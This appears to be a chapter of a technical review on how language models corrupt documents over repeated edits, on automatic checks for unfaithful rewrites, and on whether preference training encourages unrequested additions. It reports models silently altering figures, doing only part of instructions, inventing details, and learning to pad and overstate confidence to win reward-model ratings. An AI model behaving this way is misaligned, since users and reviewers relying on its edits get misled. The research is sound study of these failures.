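People often send a document back to a model many times, and each pass may introduce another unwanted change. The X-ray sentences that Belem and colleagues studied became steadily more certain with repeated paraphrasing. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured every kind of damage over longer series of edits. Their test, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, recipes, fiction and computer code.

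The difficulty in such a test is knowing what the correct result of an edit would look like. The researchers avoided it by using edits that can be undone. In one task, a model splits an organisation's accounts into a separate file for each category of expense. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one list in order of date. A perfect model would recover the original accounts. If $s$ is the original document, $M$ the model, and $x^{\rightarrow}$ and $x^{\leftarrow}$ the two instructions, then

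$$t = M(s; x^{\rightarrow}), \qquad \hat{s} = M(t; x^{\leftarrow}), \qquad \text{score} = \mathrm{sim}(s, \hat{s})$$

Here $t$ is the edited document and $\hat{s}$ is the recovered one. The similarity runs from 0 to 1, is usually written as a percentage, and is calculated differently in each field. For a recipe, software extracts the ingredients, the steps and the tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot.

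Ten of these round trips make 20 interactions, each trip starting from the document the previous one produced. The researchers tested 19 models this way. The table shows the three best and two weaker ones. A severe error is a round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a severe error (%) | Share of all damage due to severe errors (%) |
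|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1 | 86.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2 | 80.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4 | 46.1 | 35.5 | 85.8 | 90.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4 | 95.7 |

The three best models' scores fell by an average of 25% by the end. Laban and colleagues describe this as corrupting a quarter of the document's content, but the score gives some mistakes more weight than others.

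If the loss were the same proportion $r$ at every interaction, then

$$(1 - r)^{20} = 0.75, \qquad r = 1 - 0.75^{1/20} \approx 0.014$$

or about 1.4% each time. That sounds like a slow leak, the sort of wear that a user could put right with an occasional read-through. It is a poor description of what happened. For one thing, the rate wasn't constant. The first round trip cost the three models about 5% on average, where a steady 1.4% per interaction would have cost 2.8%.

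The damage was concentrated in a few bad edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no severe errors in 62% of its runs. Averaged over all its runs, it lost 19.2 points to severe errors and only 3 to smaller ones. The severe errors all fell in the other 38% of runs, which must therefore have lost about 50 points each to them on average, before any later recovery. So a user who handed over a document for 20 edits would probably get back something close to the original, rather than one missing a quarter of its content, but could get back a badly damaged document. Several clean edits in a row are also weak evidence that the next one will be clean. GPT-5.4 had made a severe error in 13.9% of runs after two interactions, 42.5% after ten and 55.2% after twenty.

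### What kind of damage it was

The results don't show how much of the damage consisted of additions. In 38 of the fields, the researchers could count the main elements of a document, such as the ingredients in a recipe. They split the loss into deletion and corruption:

$$\text{coverage} = \min\!\left(\frac{n_{\text{after}}}{n_{\text{before}}},\, 1\right), \qquad \text{deletion} = 1 - \text{coverage}, \qquad \text{corruption} = \text{coverage} - \text{score}$$

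If a recipe has ten ingredients and the recovered version has nine and a score of 0.7, deletion is 0.1 and corruption is 0.2. If the recovered version has twelve ingredients instead, coverage is capped at 1, so deletion is 0 and the whole loss counts as corruption. The two invented ingredients are then in the same category as a wrong quantity.

By this measure, deletion accounts for 70% to 73% of the damage by the weaker models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 nano, but only 22% to 27% for the better ones, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which mostly altered content instead. A user may notice that a document has become shorter, but an altered figure is hard to spot. In a second analysis, the researchers labelled individual failures by type, and 35% were deletions. The labels closest to additions are hallucination and duplicated content, but the paper reports them only in a combined total with wrong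 arithmetic, broken formatting and several other faults.

Some of the damage comes from models doing less than the user asked, such as failing to convert the accounts back from euros. GPT-5.4 reviewed a sample of the edits and found that about one in six carried out only part of the instruction.

### Which documents suffered most

The kind of document made a large difference, and models generally did better with repetitive, structured files than with ordinary prose. In Python code, 17 of the 19 models ended with a score of at least 98, the researchers' standard for being ready to work unsupervised. Gemini 3.1 Pro met that standard in only 11 of the 52 fields.

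GPT-5.4 also did worse on longer documents, finishing with 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Each session in the main test included some related files that the task didn't require, and without them GPT-5.4's final score rose from 71.5 to 77.8. It therefore seems safer to give a model only a short passage than a whole folder of files.

Four OpenAI models did worse, by 6 points on average, when Laban and colleagues gave them tools for reading files, writing files and running code. GPT-5.2 had the smallest drop, from 66.1 to 63.4, and GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3. The tools let the models change single lines instead of writing out the whole document again, but the models still wrote out many files in full. The researchers describe their set-up as basic, so a better editing tool might still help.

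In a smaller test with one set of documents per field, GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 after ten round trips of the same edit, but only 66.9 when the edits varied. The researchers also couldn't test users' most casual requests, such as "Improve the writing style", because they have no exact reverse. The 25% figure therefore applies to demanding, precisely specified changes to whole documents. It can't be applied to 20 rounds of polishing an email, where the damage could be smaller or harder to define.

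The result also covers only models from March 2026 and earlier. OpenAI's scores rose from 14.7 with GPT-4o to 71.5 with GPT-5.4, whose tested versions are 16 months apart, so later models have probably improved on the 25%. In the test, stronger models weren't much better than weaker ones at avoiding small errors, but they made severe errors later and less often. This is an improvement, though it also gives users more time to stop checking before a severe error appears.

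A rough comparison of the document before and after is also an unreliable check. Laban and colleagues compared their detailed scores with several general measures of similarity, focusing on cases where the two versions were about the same length. Embedding-based scores correlated with the detailed scores at roughly 0.4 at best, and they tended to rate damaged documents as close to the original. GPT-5.4 did only slightly better, at 0.47, when asked to judge whether the two versions meant the same thing.

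## Checking a rewrite when there is no correct version to compare

Someone who asks a model to simplify a leaflet usually has no correct simplification to compare the result with. Researchers sometimes have one, because they can test systems on documents that people have already simplified and score the output by how much wording it shares with the human version. A reference-free check instead compares the rewrite with the source text, with outside evidence such as a medical textbook, or with both.

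Even when a human version exists, measuring how much wording a rewrite shares with it is a poor way to detect additions. *Overview of the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Task 2* (Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues) describes an entry in a competition for simplifying scientific abstracts. In 81% of 666 abstracts, the entry kept adding text after it had covered everything in the source. Its score for overlap with human versions was still among the highest in the comparison.

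### Entailment scores

Many reference-free checks use a model trained to recognise entailment. Given a source passage and a sentence from the rewrite, it estimates the probability that the passage entails the sentence. SummaC, from 2022, compares each sentence of a summary with each sentence of the source. AlignScore, from 2023, uses longer chunks of the source. The basic score takes each rewrite sentence's highest support from any source passage, then averages these values. If the source has passages $p_1, \dots, p_m$, the rewrite has sentences $r_1, \dots, r_n$, and $e(p, r)$ is the estimated support, then

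$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j}\; e(p_j, r_i)$$

Suppose a model turns the made-up report on drug A into five sentences. Three restate the source and get 0.95 each. The fourth is a true definition, "A placebo is a dummy treatment with no active ingredient." The fifth is false: "The trial lasted 12 weeks." The source contains neither the definition nor the duration, so both get 0.10, and the score is

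$$\frac{3(0.95) + 2(0.10)}{5} = 0.61$$

Deleting either the false sentence or the definition raises the score to $2.95 / 4 \approx 0.74$, so the check doesn't distinguish a harmful sentence from a helpful one.

Counting sentences instead of averaging probabilities doesn't solve this. *Faithful by Design* (2026) scored 1,800 model-written summaries of clinical trials by the share of sentences with an entailment probability above 0.5. By that rule the drug A rewrite gets 0.60, and deleting either unsupported sentence raises it to 0.75. The summaries were for three audiences, and those for an audience that needs more explanation will tend to score lower even if every explanation is true.

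Averaging also hides rare errors. If 19 sentences get 0.95 and one with an invented dose gets 0.10, the average is 0.91. Scoring a sentence by the single passage that supports it most can give a low score to a correct inference that needs two passages. In the George Harrison example, one sentence could give his date of birth and another the album's release date, and neither alone entails that he was 25. Longer passages help if one contains both facts.

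### Questions, claims and judges

A question-answering check tests details rather than whole sentences. Software picks a phrase from the rewrite, such as "12 weeks", and a model writes a question that the phrase answers: "How long did the trial last?" Another model answers the question from the source text, and the software compares the two answers. If the source gives a different answer or none, the detail is unsupported. QAFactEval, from 2022, works this way and first discards questions that can't be answered sensibly.

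QuestEval (2021) also generates questions from the source and checks whether the rewrite contains the answers. These questions can reveal omissions but not additions, because a rewrite can contain every answer and still include an invented dose.

Other systems split the rewrite into claims. "In a 12-week trial of 120 adults, drug A may have lowered blood pressure" becomes one claim about the duration, one about the number of people and one about the result. A model checks each claim, and *HalluScan* (2026) gives the usual score:

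$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{number of supported claims}}{\text{number of claims}}$$

Here it is 2/3, and the checker can point to the duration as the problem. But a claim can lose its meaning when taken out of context. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, give the example "This is not considered overpopulation", which nobody can check without knowing what "this" refers to. They discarded about 42% of the statements in their collection because a model judged them too unclear to verify on their own.

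The simplest method to set up is to give a language model the source, the rewrite and a definition of an error, and have it judge whether the rewrite contains any errors. Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025) found in *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* that their judge did better with one sentence at a time than with a whole paragraph.

A judge's verdict depends heavily on whether it is prompted to check faithfulness or factuality. Valjakka and colleagues tested a factuality prompt that includes the rule that "additional correct details not in the reference are NOT hallucinations". *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) takes a middle position for clinical notes. Its judge accepts an inference that a trained clinician would draw from the symptoms, but must reject a drug dose or a test that was never mentioned in the conversation with the patient. That rule suits medical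 notes well, but it relies on the judge to predict correctly what a clinician would infer.

### FactPICO's test of the older checks

In 2024 Joseph and colleagues used Kendall's correlation to compare several checks with the medical students' ratings in FactPICO. This correlation is 1 if two sets of scores rank the summaries in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| Check | Correlation with experts' average rating |
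|---|---|
| DAE (entailment between pairs of linked words) | 0.15 |
| AlignScore | 0.24 |
| QAFactEval | 0.29 |
| QuestEval | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.48 |

Three small language models did much worse as judges, at 0.05 to 0.08. GPT-4 often gave high marks to inaccurate summaries, and some of its written reasons ignored critical errors.

The older checks also penalised rephrasing more than the students did. QAFactEval gave Alpaca's mostly copied summaries an average of 3.68 on a scale from 1 to 5, and GPT-4's 1.98. The students' averages for the two models differed by only 0.2 on a scale from 1 to 4.

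This test covered the trial's design and findings but not added information, because checking additions would have required outside evidence. It therefore doesn't show how well any of the checks detect false explanations.

### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work uses LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines 11 datasets. Its test set has 29,320 claims, each with a source document and a human label for whether the document supports the claim. Developers report balanced accuracy, the average of two rates:

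$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{supported claims accepted}}{\text{all supported claims}} + \frac{\text{unsupported claims caught}}{\text{all unsupported claims}}\right)$$

Guessing would score 50%. In *ThinknCheck* (2026), GPT-4o scores 75.9%, the specialised checker MiniCheck scores 77.4%, and a new checker with only a billion parameters scores 78.1%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that their own system scores 79.51%, level with the 79.45% scored by the best published rival, Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max.

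GauntletScore queries two or three models from different companies about each part of a claim, and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. Hobbs and Hinson sell the system, but they settled its design before running the test and published its verdict on every claim, so others can check the score. They also tested each of the three models alone on a sample of 2,992 claims.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted (%) | Unsupported claims caught (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
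|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 82.5 | 77.5 | 80.0 |
| Model A, specialised | 89.5 | 67.8 | 78.7 |
| Model B, specialised | 89.0 | 66.6 | 77.8 |
| Model C, general-purpose | 79.7 | 79.5 | 79.6 |

The models have similar overall scores but make different mistakes. Model A misses about a third of the unsupported claims, while model C wrongly rejects a fifth of the supported ones.

False alarms matter most when errors are rare. Suppose a rewrite contains 20 claims, two of them unsupported. At its rates in this sample, GauntletScore would flag one or two of the unsupported claims and about three of the 18 supported ones. About two out of three flags would be false alarms, and a user who checked several flags might soon stop checking.

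Some apparent mistakes are faults in the benchmark. Seo and colleagues took 1,749 items from 14 datasets, including all 11 in LLM-AggreFact, and re-examined those where models disagreed with the human label but gave convincing reasons. They judged 6.7% of the 1,749 items to be mislabelled and another 9.1% ambiguous. After they corrected or removed these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 76 to 86 out of 100 on a measure that balances the two labels, and MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth. The corrections probably favour the models somewhat, since nobody re-examined wrong labels that the models agreed with.

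Label errors also make small leads on the benchmark hard to interpret. GauntletScore ranks above nimble-v4-max because of AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries on which it scores almost nine points higher. Without that dataset, nimble-v4-max would lead by about 0.8 points on average. AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported claims in the test set. It is also the dataset that Seo and colleagues' corrections changed the most, reducing the number of unsupported items in their sample from 47 to 21.

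*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash find unsupported content in news summaries. The models matched the original human labels 86% to 89% of the time. These figures are plain accuracy, so they aren't directly comparable with the lower LLM-AggreFact results. In one of the two datasets, a checker that approved every summary would be right 82% of the time. When both models disagreed with the original label, two of the researchers reviewed the case and usually sided with the models. They had read the models' explanations first, which may have swayed them.

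A checker's accuracy also depends on the subject and language. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, *ThinknCheck* reports 64.7% for its own checker and 50% for MiniCheck, no better than guessing. In Alfano and colleagues' tests, MiniCheck scored 79.1% in English but 66.1% in French.

Automatic checkers of this kind also produce some of the published hallucination rates for language models. Hobbs and Hinson cite a leaderboard by the company Vectara from October 2026, on which the newest models from four large developers had rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarising a given text, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4.1, from April 2025. The newer models may be adding more unsupported material, but a checker that compares a summary only with its source can't show whether that material is false, so these rates don't establish that newer summaries mislead readers more.

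### Detecting unsupported sentences in simplified science

The 2025 SimpleText competition set a task much closer to rewriting. Entrants had to find "spurious" sentences in simplified scientific abstracts that systems had produced for earlier rounds. Some of the additions have nothing to do with the original abstract. For example, the simplification of an abstract about enlarging digital images without jagged edges ends with the claim that the methods "are designed to help people with mental health problems".

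Vendeville and colleagues suggest that such sentences arise because many systems simplify an abstract one sentence at a time. After simplifying the sentence it was given, a model may add whatever would plausibly come next, without having seen the rest of the abstract.

The best entry that used the source abstracts labelled 98% of 3,379 sentences correctly, and the best entry without them reached 91%. About 90% of the test sentences were spurious, so a program that called every sentence spurious would do almost as well as the second entry, which itself called nearly every sentence spurious. Its score therefore doesn't support Vendeville and colleagues' conclusion that detection can be highly accurate even without the source. The organisers acknowledge that the imbalance may explain part of the result.

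A better measure here is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a checker rates a randomly chosen spurious sentence as more spurious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would score 0.5. The best entries scored 0.98 with access to the source and 0.70 without it.

Even the 98% is not an accuracy rate for finding falsehoods, because the organisers called a sentence spurious if software could match no more than 10% of its words or word pieces to the source. A true definition would usually count as spurious, and a faithful paraphrase in new words might too. This may explain a strange result from one team's paper, *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches* (Marturi and Elwazzan, 2025). The team's entailment model alone was right only 35% of the time, while giving the same answer for every sentence would have been right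 90% of the time. Marturi and Elwazzan blame the model's sensitivity to phrasing. But it missed most of the spurious sentences, as one would expect if many of them kept the source's meaning in different words.

A second task used 2,659 sentences that people had labelled for 14 types of error. The best system was fairly good at recognising sentences with no error, scoring 0.76 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms (1 is perfect). For errors in the information itself, no system scored above about 0.30. Vendeville and colleagues suggest that software could set aside the error-free sentences and people could check a sample of the rest.

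### Additions that the source cannot confirm

*PlainQAFact* looks up elaborations in outside medical references. To develop and test it, You and Guo built PlainFact, a collection of 200 plain-language summaries of Cochrane reviews, written by the reviews' own authors. Of its 2,740 sentences, 44% are elaborations, and two-thirds of those have no related sentence in the review's abstract.

The 44% figure is less exact than it looks. Two annotators judged whether each sentence went beyond the abstract, and their agreement was only 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A third person settled the disagreements. Sometimes an annotator had missed the supporting passage, but often the two disagreed about how much a general background remark added.

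*PlainQAFact* works in four steps:

1. A classifier labels each sentence of the summary as a simplification of the abstract or an elaboration.
2. For elaborations only, a search tool retrieves passages from medical textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work.
3. Models extract key phrases from the sentence, turn them into questions, and answer the questions from the evidence. For a simplification, the evidence is the abstract. For an elaboration, it is the abstract and the retrieved passages.
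4. Software scores how closely the answers match the original phrases, then combines the sentence scores.

If $n_s$ simplifications have an average score of $\bar{s}$ and $n_e$ elaborations have an average of $\bar{e}$, the result is

$$\text{PlainQAFact} = \frac{\bar{s}\, n_s + \bar{e}\, n_e}{n_s + n_e}$$

The formula only averages the scores of all the sentences, so it needs outside evidence to favor deleting a false elaboration over deleting a true one. Suppose that in the drug A example, evidence from a textbook raises the score for the definition of placebo from 0.10 to 0.90, while the score for the false duration stays at 0.10. The two elaborations then average 0.50, and the overall score is $(3 \times 0.95 + 2 \times 0.50)/5 = 0.77$. Deleting the false sentence raises the overall score to 0.94, while deleting the definition now lowers it to 0.74.

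This works for definitions because textbooks contain them. But only 82 of PlainFact's 1,213 elaborations are definitions, while 512 concern methods or results. A textbook can't confirm how long one trial lasted, so a true duration might score as badly as an invented one.

You and Guo tested the checker on PlainFact and on FareBio, a set of summaries written by seven language models. The table gives the AUC as a percentage, which here is the chance that a factual summary scores higher than a non-factual one.

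| Check | PlainFact | FareBio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 99.2 | 75.7 |
| *PlainQAFact* | 96.4 | 66.1 |
| QAFactEval | 96.4 | 81.6 |
| AlignScore | 92.5 | 81.0 |
| SummaC | 74.1 | 82.5 |
| QuestEval | 70.1 | 86.4 |

On PlainFact, *PlainQAFact* ties with QAFactEval, which uses no outside evidence. On summaries containing only elaborations, it scored 83.3, about four points above QAFactEval, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. GPT-4o scored 88.7 on the same summaries, but its scores varied much more between runs. Retrieval clearly helped in a separate test on elaborations, where *PlainQAFact* scored 72.7 with the abstract alone and 81.0 when it also used the textbooks and StatPearls.

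PlainFact is an easy test, however, because its false sentences are artificial. GPT-4o made them by altering every true sentence in a summary. A real rewrite is more likely to have one false sentence among ten true ones, and the error is more likely to be one that a model would rate as plausible. GPT-4o's near-perfect score may also be partly due to its having written the errors. You and Guo repeated the test on a similar collection, again with artificial errors, which they made by swapping medical terms for related ones. *PlainQAFact* still did best among the automatic checks.

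FareBio contains real model-written summaries, and on it *PlainQAFact* did worse than every other check in the table. Its margin of error included the score expected from guessing. The *PlainQAFact* paper fairly points out that FareBio has only 33 non-factual summaries and that some of its labels are wrong, but the paper's own analysis also found faults in the checker. In one summary, a range of results ended in a "0" that wasn't in the source. The checker extracted the word "physicians" from the sentence instead of the numbers, generated a question about that word, and got a matching answer, so it never tested the false value.

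### What claim-by-claim checks miss

A checker that examines one claim at a time can't detect a false impression created by how the claims fit together. For example, placing an accurate sentence under a misleading heading wouldn't change the score. GauntletScore's reports list opinions without scoring them, so calling a trial result "encouraging" probably wouldn't change the score either.

A check that uses outside evidence can miss a misleading analogy. With access to an engineering textbook, it would pass the statement about boilers without catching that the comparison of drug A to a boiler is misleading. A check against the source alone would flag the comparison, but it would also flag every good definition the rewrite added. The model judges that rate analogies and the judge that compares the certainty of two texts were built to catch such faults, but they also make errors.

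Checkers can also pass a true fact that a rewrite credits to the wrong source. Suppose a summary includes the sentence "A review of inhalers found that smoking damages the lungs." A textbook supports the statement about smoking, so a checker that ignores the attribution will pass the sentence, even if the review didn't cover smoking. Hobbs and Hinson describe a real mistake like this from their own company. An AI-drafted message credited a lawyer with winning or arguing a case that he had only written about. The sentence read naturally and went out unchecked, and their system flagged it later. A checker can catch such errors by testing the claimed link between the person and the case, not just whether both exist.

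The outside evidence can be wrong, out of date or about something else. One PlainFact sentence correctly describes a contraceptive patch as a small, thin, adhesive square. *PlainQAFact* retrieved a passage about dressings for skin grafts, answered "nonstick dressing", and gave the true sentence a low score. A language model's own knowledge is a poor substitute for evidence. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, reports that leading models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1 when they relied on what they had learned in training. The task was harder than most rewriting checks, since the models had to choose between several degrees of accuracy. Providing carefully selected evidence helped more than using a more capable model.

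### Marking additions for a human reader

Another approach is for software to mark everything in the rewrite that the source doesn't contain and let a person decide what to keep. The software then doesn't have to determine whether an addition is true. In the drug A example, it would mark both the definition and the duration, and anyone who knew the trial would delete the false one.

Marking works best when the user asked for little or no new content. After a request to fix the grammar, an ordinary document comparison can show every changed word without any AI, including an extra citation, a "Friday" that became "Fridays" or a missing "perhaps". It has to show deletions as well as additions to catch lost hedges. In these cases the user is often the author, who is well placed to notice a change in meaning.

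After a request to explain or simplify, nearly every word may differ from the original, so the software has to compare meanings. PlainFact showed that people don't agree well on what counts as new. *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), a competition in marking hallucinated passages in 14 languages, also reports high disagreement among its human annotators. If a tool marked every elaboration in summaries like PlainFact's, it would highlight 44% of the sentences, nearly all of them true. A patient who needed the explanation could do little with the marks except trust the text less.

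| | Automatic verdict | Marks for a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| True definition | Wrongly rejected unless the checker has suitable evidence | Marked, and an informed reader keeps it |
| Invented detail | Often caught, but rejected along with true details | Marked, and someone who knows the facts deletes it |
| Changed order or tone | Usually missed | Missed unless the reader compares the whole texts |
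| Main cost | False alarms and false reassurance | The reader's time |

The two approaches can be combined. In Hobbs and Hinson's test, models A and B both confidently accepted 5,911 claims and were right about 98.7% of them. A reviewer could reasonably skip such claims, though they made up only a fifth of the total. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) ranks passages of a clinical summary by how strongly the model's internal attention linked them to the source, so a reviewer can start with the weakest. In one test the 20 lowest-ranked passages were all at least partly unsupported, but a language model had labelled them. With a general-purpose model, most versions of the ranking did little better than chance.

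Reviewers also seem to do better when they have a proposed verdict to examine. In *DeepFact* (2026), which covers long AI-written research reports, experts were 90.9% accurate after several rounds of auditing verdicts and the reasons for them, and less accurate when they labelled claims once from scratch. None of these studies tested whether marks help ordinary readers notice false additions, so marks on a patient leaflet are more useful to a clinician who reviews it before it goes out than to the patient.

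## Does training for helpfulness encourage unrequested additions?

Developers use preference training partly to make models more helpful, and it is easy to suspect this training of causing unrequested additions. If people give high ratings to answers that look thorough, a model may learn to add material even to a text that needed only a comma. The argument has four premises:

1. People and reward models give higher ratings to longer, more detailed and more confident answers.
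2. Preference training therefore makes a model's answers longer, more detailed and more confident.
3. An answer with more claims contains more false ones.
4. The habit carries over to rewriting, where the source text already supplies the content.

Nearly all the research concerns models that answer questions from memory. It supports the first three premises fairly well, with some important exceptions. But there is little evidence for the fourth premise, which the argument needs in order to apply to rewriting.

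### Which answers get high ratings

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied length in three collections of preference data: human ratings of answers to general questions, votes on answers to technical questions, and automatically generated preferences between replies in a conversation. In all three, the longer answer was preferred slightly more often than the shorter one. The reward models trained on this data favored length much more strongly, with correlations between score and length of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. When the researchers rebalanced the data on general questions so that longer answers had no advantage, the correlation disappeared. But the new reward model predicted the human choice only 52.6% of the time, down from 61.5% and barely better than guessing, so the original model had apparently learned mostly to favor longer answers.

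Confident wording has a similar advantage. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an AI's answer 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's", but only 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Relying more on confident answers is sensible if the wording reflects how likely the answer is to be right. But according to Belem and colleagues' summary, the same study found that human preference data and reward models penalise expressions of uncertainty. Training on such data would favour a confident tone whether or not the answer is right.

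Newer studies have more mixed results. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues had a model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. They then compared people's choices with those of four reward models and three language models acting as judges. The models chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time and the list 89.5% of the time. Across the five features, the correlation between the feature and the choice was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people, so on average people slightly disliked the exaggerated features that the reward model favoured. In ordinary data, longer answers are often better, so a reward model can learn to favour length itself and give high scores to padding that people don't want.

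Some of the padding in this experiment contained new claims, which someone would have to check. One original answer was that regular exercise "improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress". The longer version adds a recommendation to exercise "for at least 30 minutes daily" and a mention of lower levels of cortisol, a stress hormone.

However, the reward models also tended to favour answers with many broad claims over answers with a few specific ones, and they disagreed with the human majority on more than half of these pairs. Because a broad claim such as "exercise supports health" is hard to get wrong, a model trained on these reward models' scores might add a lot of text without adding many errors.

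The preference for length also seems to have weakened or reversed in some newer systems. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems, some rewritten to be two or three times as long. A reward model based on DeBERTa, an older language model, picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was the wordy one and 49.5% when it was the concise one. The four newer reward models did better when the correct solution was concise. Skywork-Qwen-8B, for example, scored 84.9% with concise correct solutions and 71.0% with wordy ones. Maths problems have definite right answers, so the result may not hold for essays or explanations.

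In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the language models used as judges favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. All five judges usually preferred complete answers to truncated ones, with accuracy between 88% and 100%. Some of the apparent preference for length is therefore a reasonable preference for completeness. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes research in which two methods of removing length from the reward more than doubled the failure rate on requests where people wanted the longer answer.

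### What the model learns from the ratings

Singhal and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with these reward models. To find how much of the increase in reward came from longer answers, they grouped answers of similar length and compared the rewards before and after training within each group. The increase within groups came from changes other than length, and the rest came from longer answers.

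| Preference data | Average length before (tokens) | Average length after | Share of reward gain due to length (%) | Win rate, normal reward (%) | Win rate, length-only reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 100 | 230 | 98 | 58 | 56 |
| Technical questions | 203 | 257 | 47 | 58 | 59 |
| Conversation | 59 | 94 | 73 | 63 | 64 |

The last column comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers threw away the reward model and rewarded only length. If $L$ is a target length, the reward for an answer $y$ was

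$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

which is highest when the answer has exactly $L$ tokens. Against the untrained model's answers, this crude reward won almost as often as the real reward models, and slightly more often on two of the collections. The judges were language models, which may themselves favour length, so the win rates don't prove that people would like the answers equally well.

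In the length-only experiment, the model trained for length won 56% of comparisons on general questions, with answers averaging 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight answers from the untrained model won only 48%, even though those answers averaged 141 tokens. So the training must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a penalty for straying too far from the original model prevents mere repetition, which could push the model towards more descriptive text. If so, rewarding length would specifically produce elaboration. They didn't count the claims in the answers, so this remains a guess.

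There is less evidence on whether this training makes models add certainty. According to Belem and colleagues, the study of confident wording also compared base models (trained only to continue text) with instruction-tuned and preference-trained ones, and found that models began adding words that strengthen a claim after RLHF. But those models were answering questions, not rewriting text, and Belem and colleagues say explicitly that such findings do not establish why certainty rose in the rewrites they measured.

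The second premise is therefore well supported for models from around 2023. It is harder to judge for current models, whose developers know about length bias and can penalise it. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which models often used more words than necessary even when asked to be concise. That suggests the wordiness has persisted, but it doesn't show which stage of training produced it.

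### How more claims lead to more false ones

If each claim has a probability $p$ of being false, and the errors are independent, the chance that an answer with $n$ claims contains at least one false claim is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

At an error rate of 4% per claim, an answer with 10 claims has a 34% chance of containing at least one false claim, and an answer with 25 claims has a 64% chance. The expected number of false claims rises from 0.4 to 1.

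Real errors aren't independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name will get a whole paragraph wrong. For a given average error rate, this clustering makes an answer less likely to contain any errors, but the answers that do contain them have more. The calculation also assumes that the extra claims are as reliable as the first ones, but a model that begins with what it knows best might get the later claims wrong more often.

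In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama 2 70B supervised training on 3,200 human-written examples of requests with good replies. They then applied direct preference optimisation, using the supervised model to rate answers for how well they followed instructions. An automatic checker split the answers into single facts and looked each one up. The table gives the average number of correct and false facts per answer before and after the preference training.

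| Test | Correct before | False before | Correct after | False after | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies of 183 people | 21.1 | 26.8 | 24.6 | 35.0 | +22% |
| Factual requests from a general test of helpfulness | 16.7 | 29.0 | 22.9 | 34.6 | +64% |
| Other knowledge-heavy requests | 21.2 | 25.8 | 28.1 | 26.8 | +69% |

False facts increased in all three tests, as the third premise implies, but the share of added facts that were false varied widely. In the biographies, the answers gained 3.5 correct facts and 8.2 false ones, so about 70% of the net addition was false, compared with 56% of the facts before. In the last test, the longer answers gained 6.9 correct facts and only 1 false one.

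Lin and colleagues think the difference comes from how much the model learned about a subject in training. The preference-trained model wrote a detailed biography with many errors when asked about Marianne McAndrew, an actor who probably appeared little in its training data. Its details about better-known people were mostly right. Additions are riskiest when the model has to supply a fact that few texts contain, such as the length of one small trial.

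Supervised training added more false facts in this experiment than preference training did. The base model, prompted with five sample biographies, produced 13.5 false facts per biography. Supervised training raised that to 26.8, and preference training then raised it to 35.0. The base model also gave fewer correct facts, 15.3 per biography, so part of the increase comes from longer output.

A pilot study with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 suggests another part of the explanation. The researchers trained it on biographies that a model had written with the help of retrieved documents. These biographies were more accurate than anything the small model could write unaided, yet training on them made it less accurate. The damage was severe with preference training. The trained model made 20.7 errors per biography when the preferred examples came from its own output, and 34.9 when they came from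 the version with documents. This is probably because the examples contained facts the model had never learned, and a few hundred biographies taught it to state facts at that level of detail without teaching it all the facts themselves.

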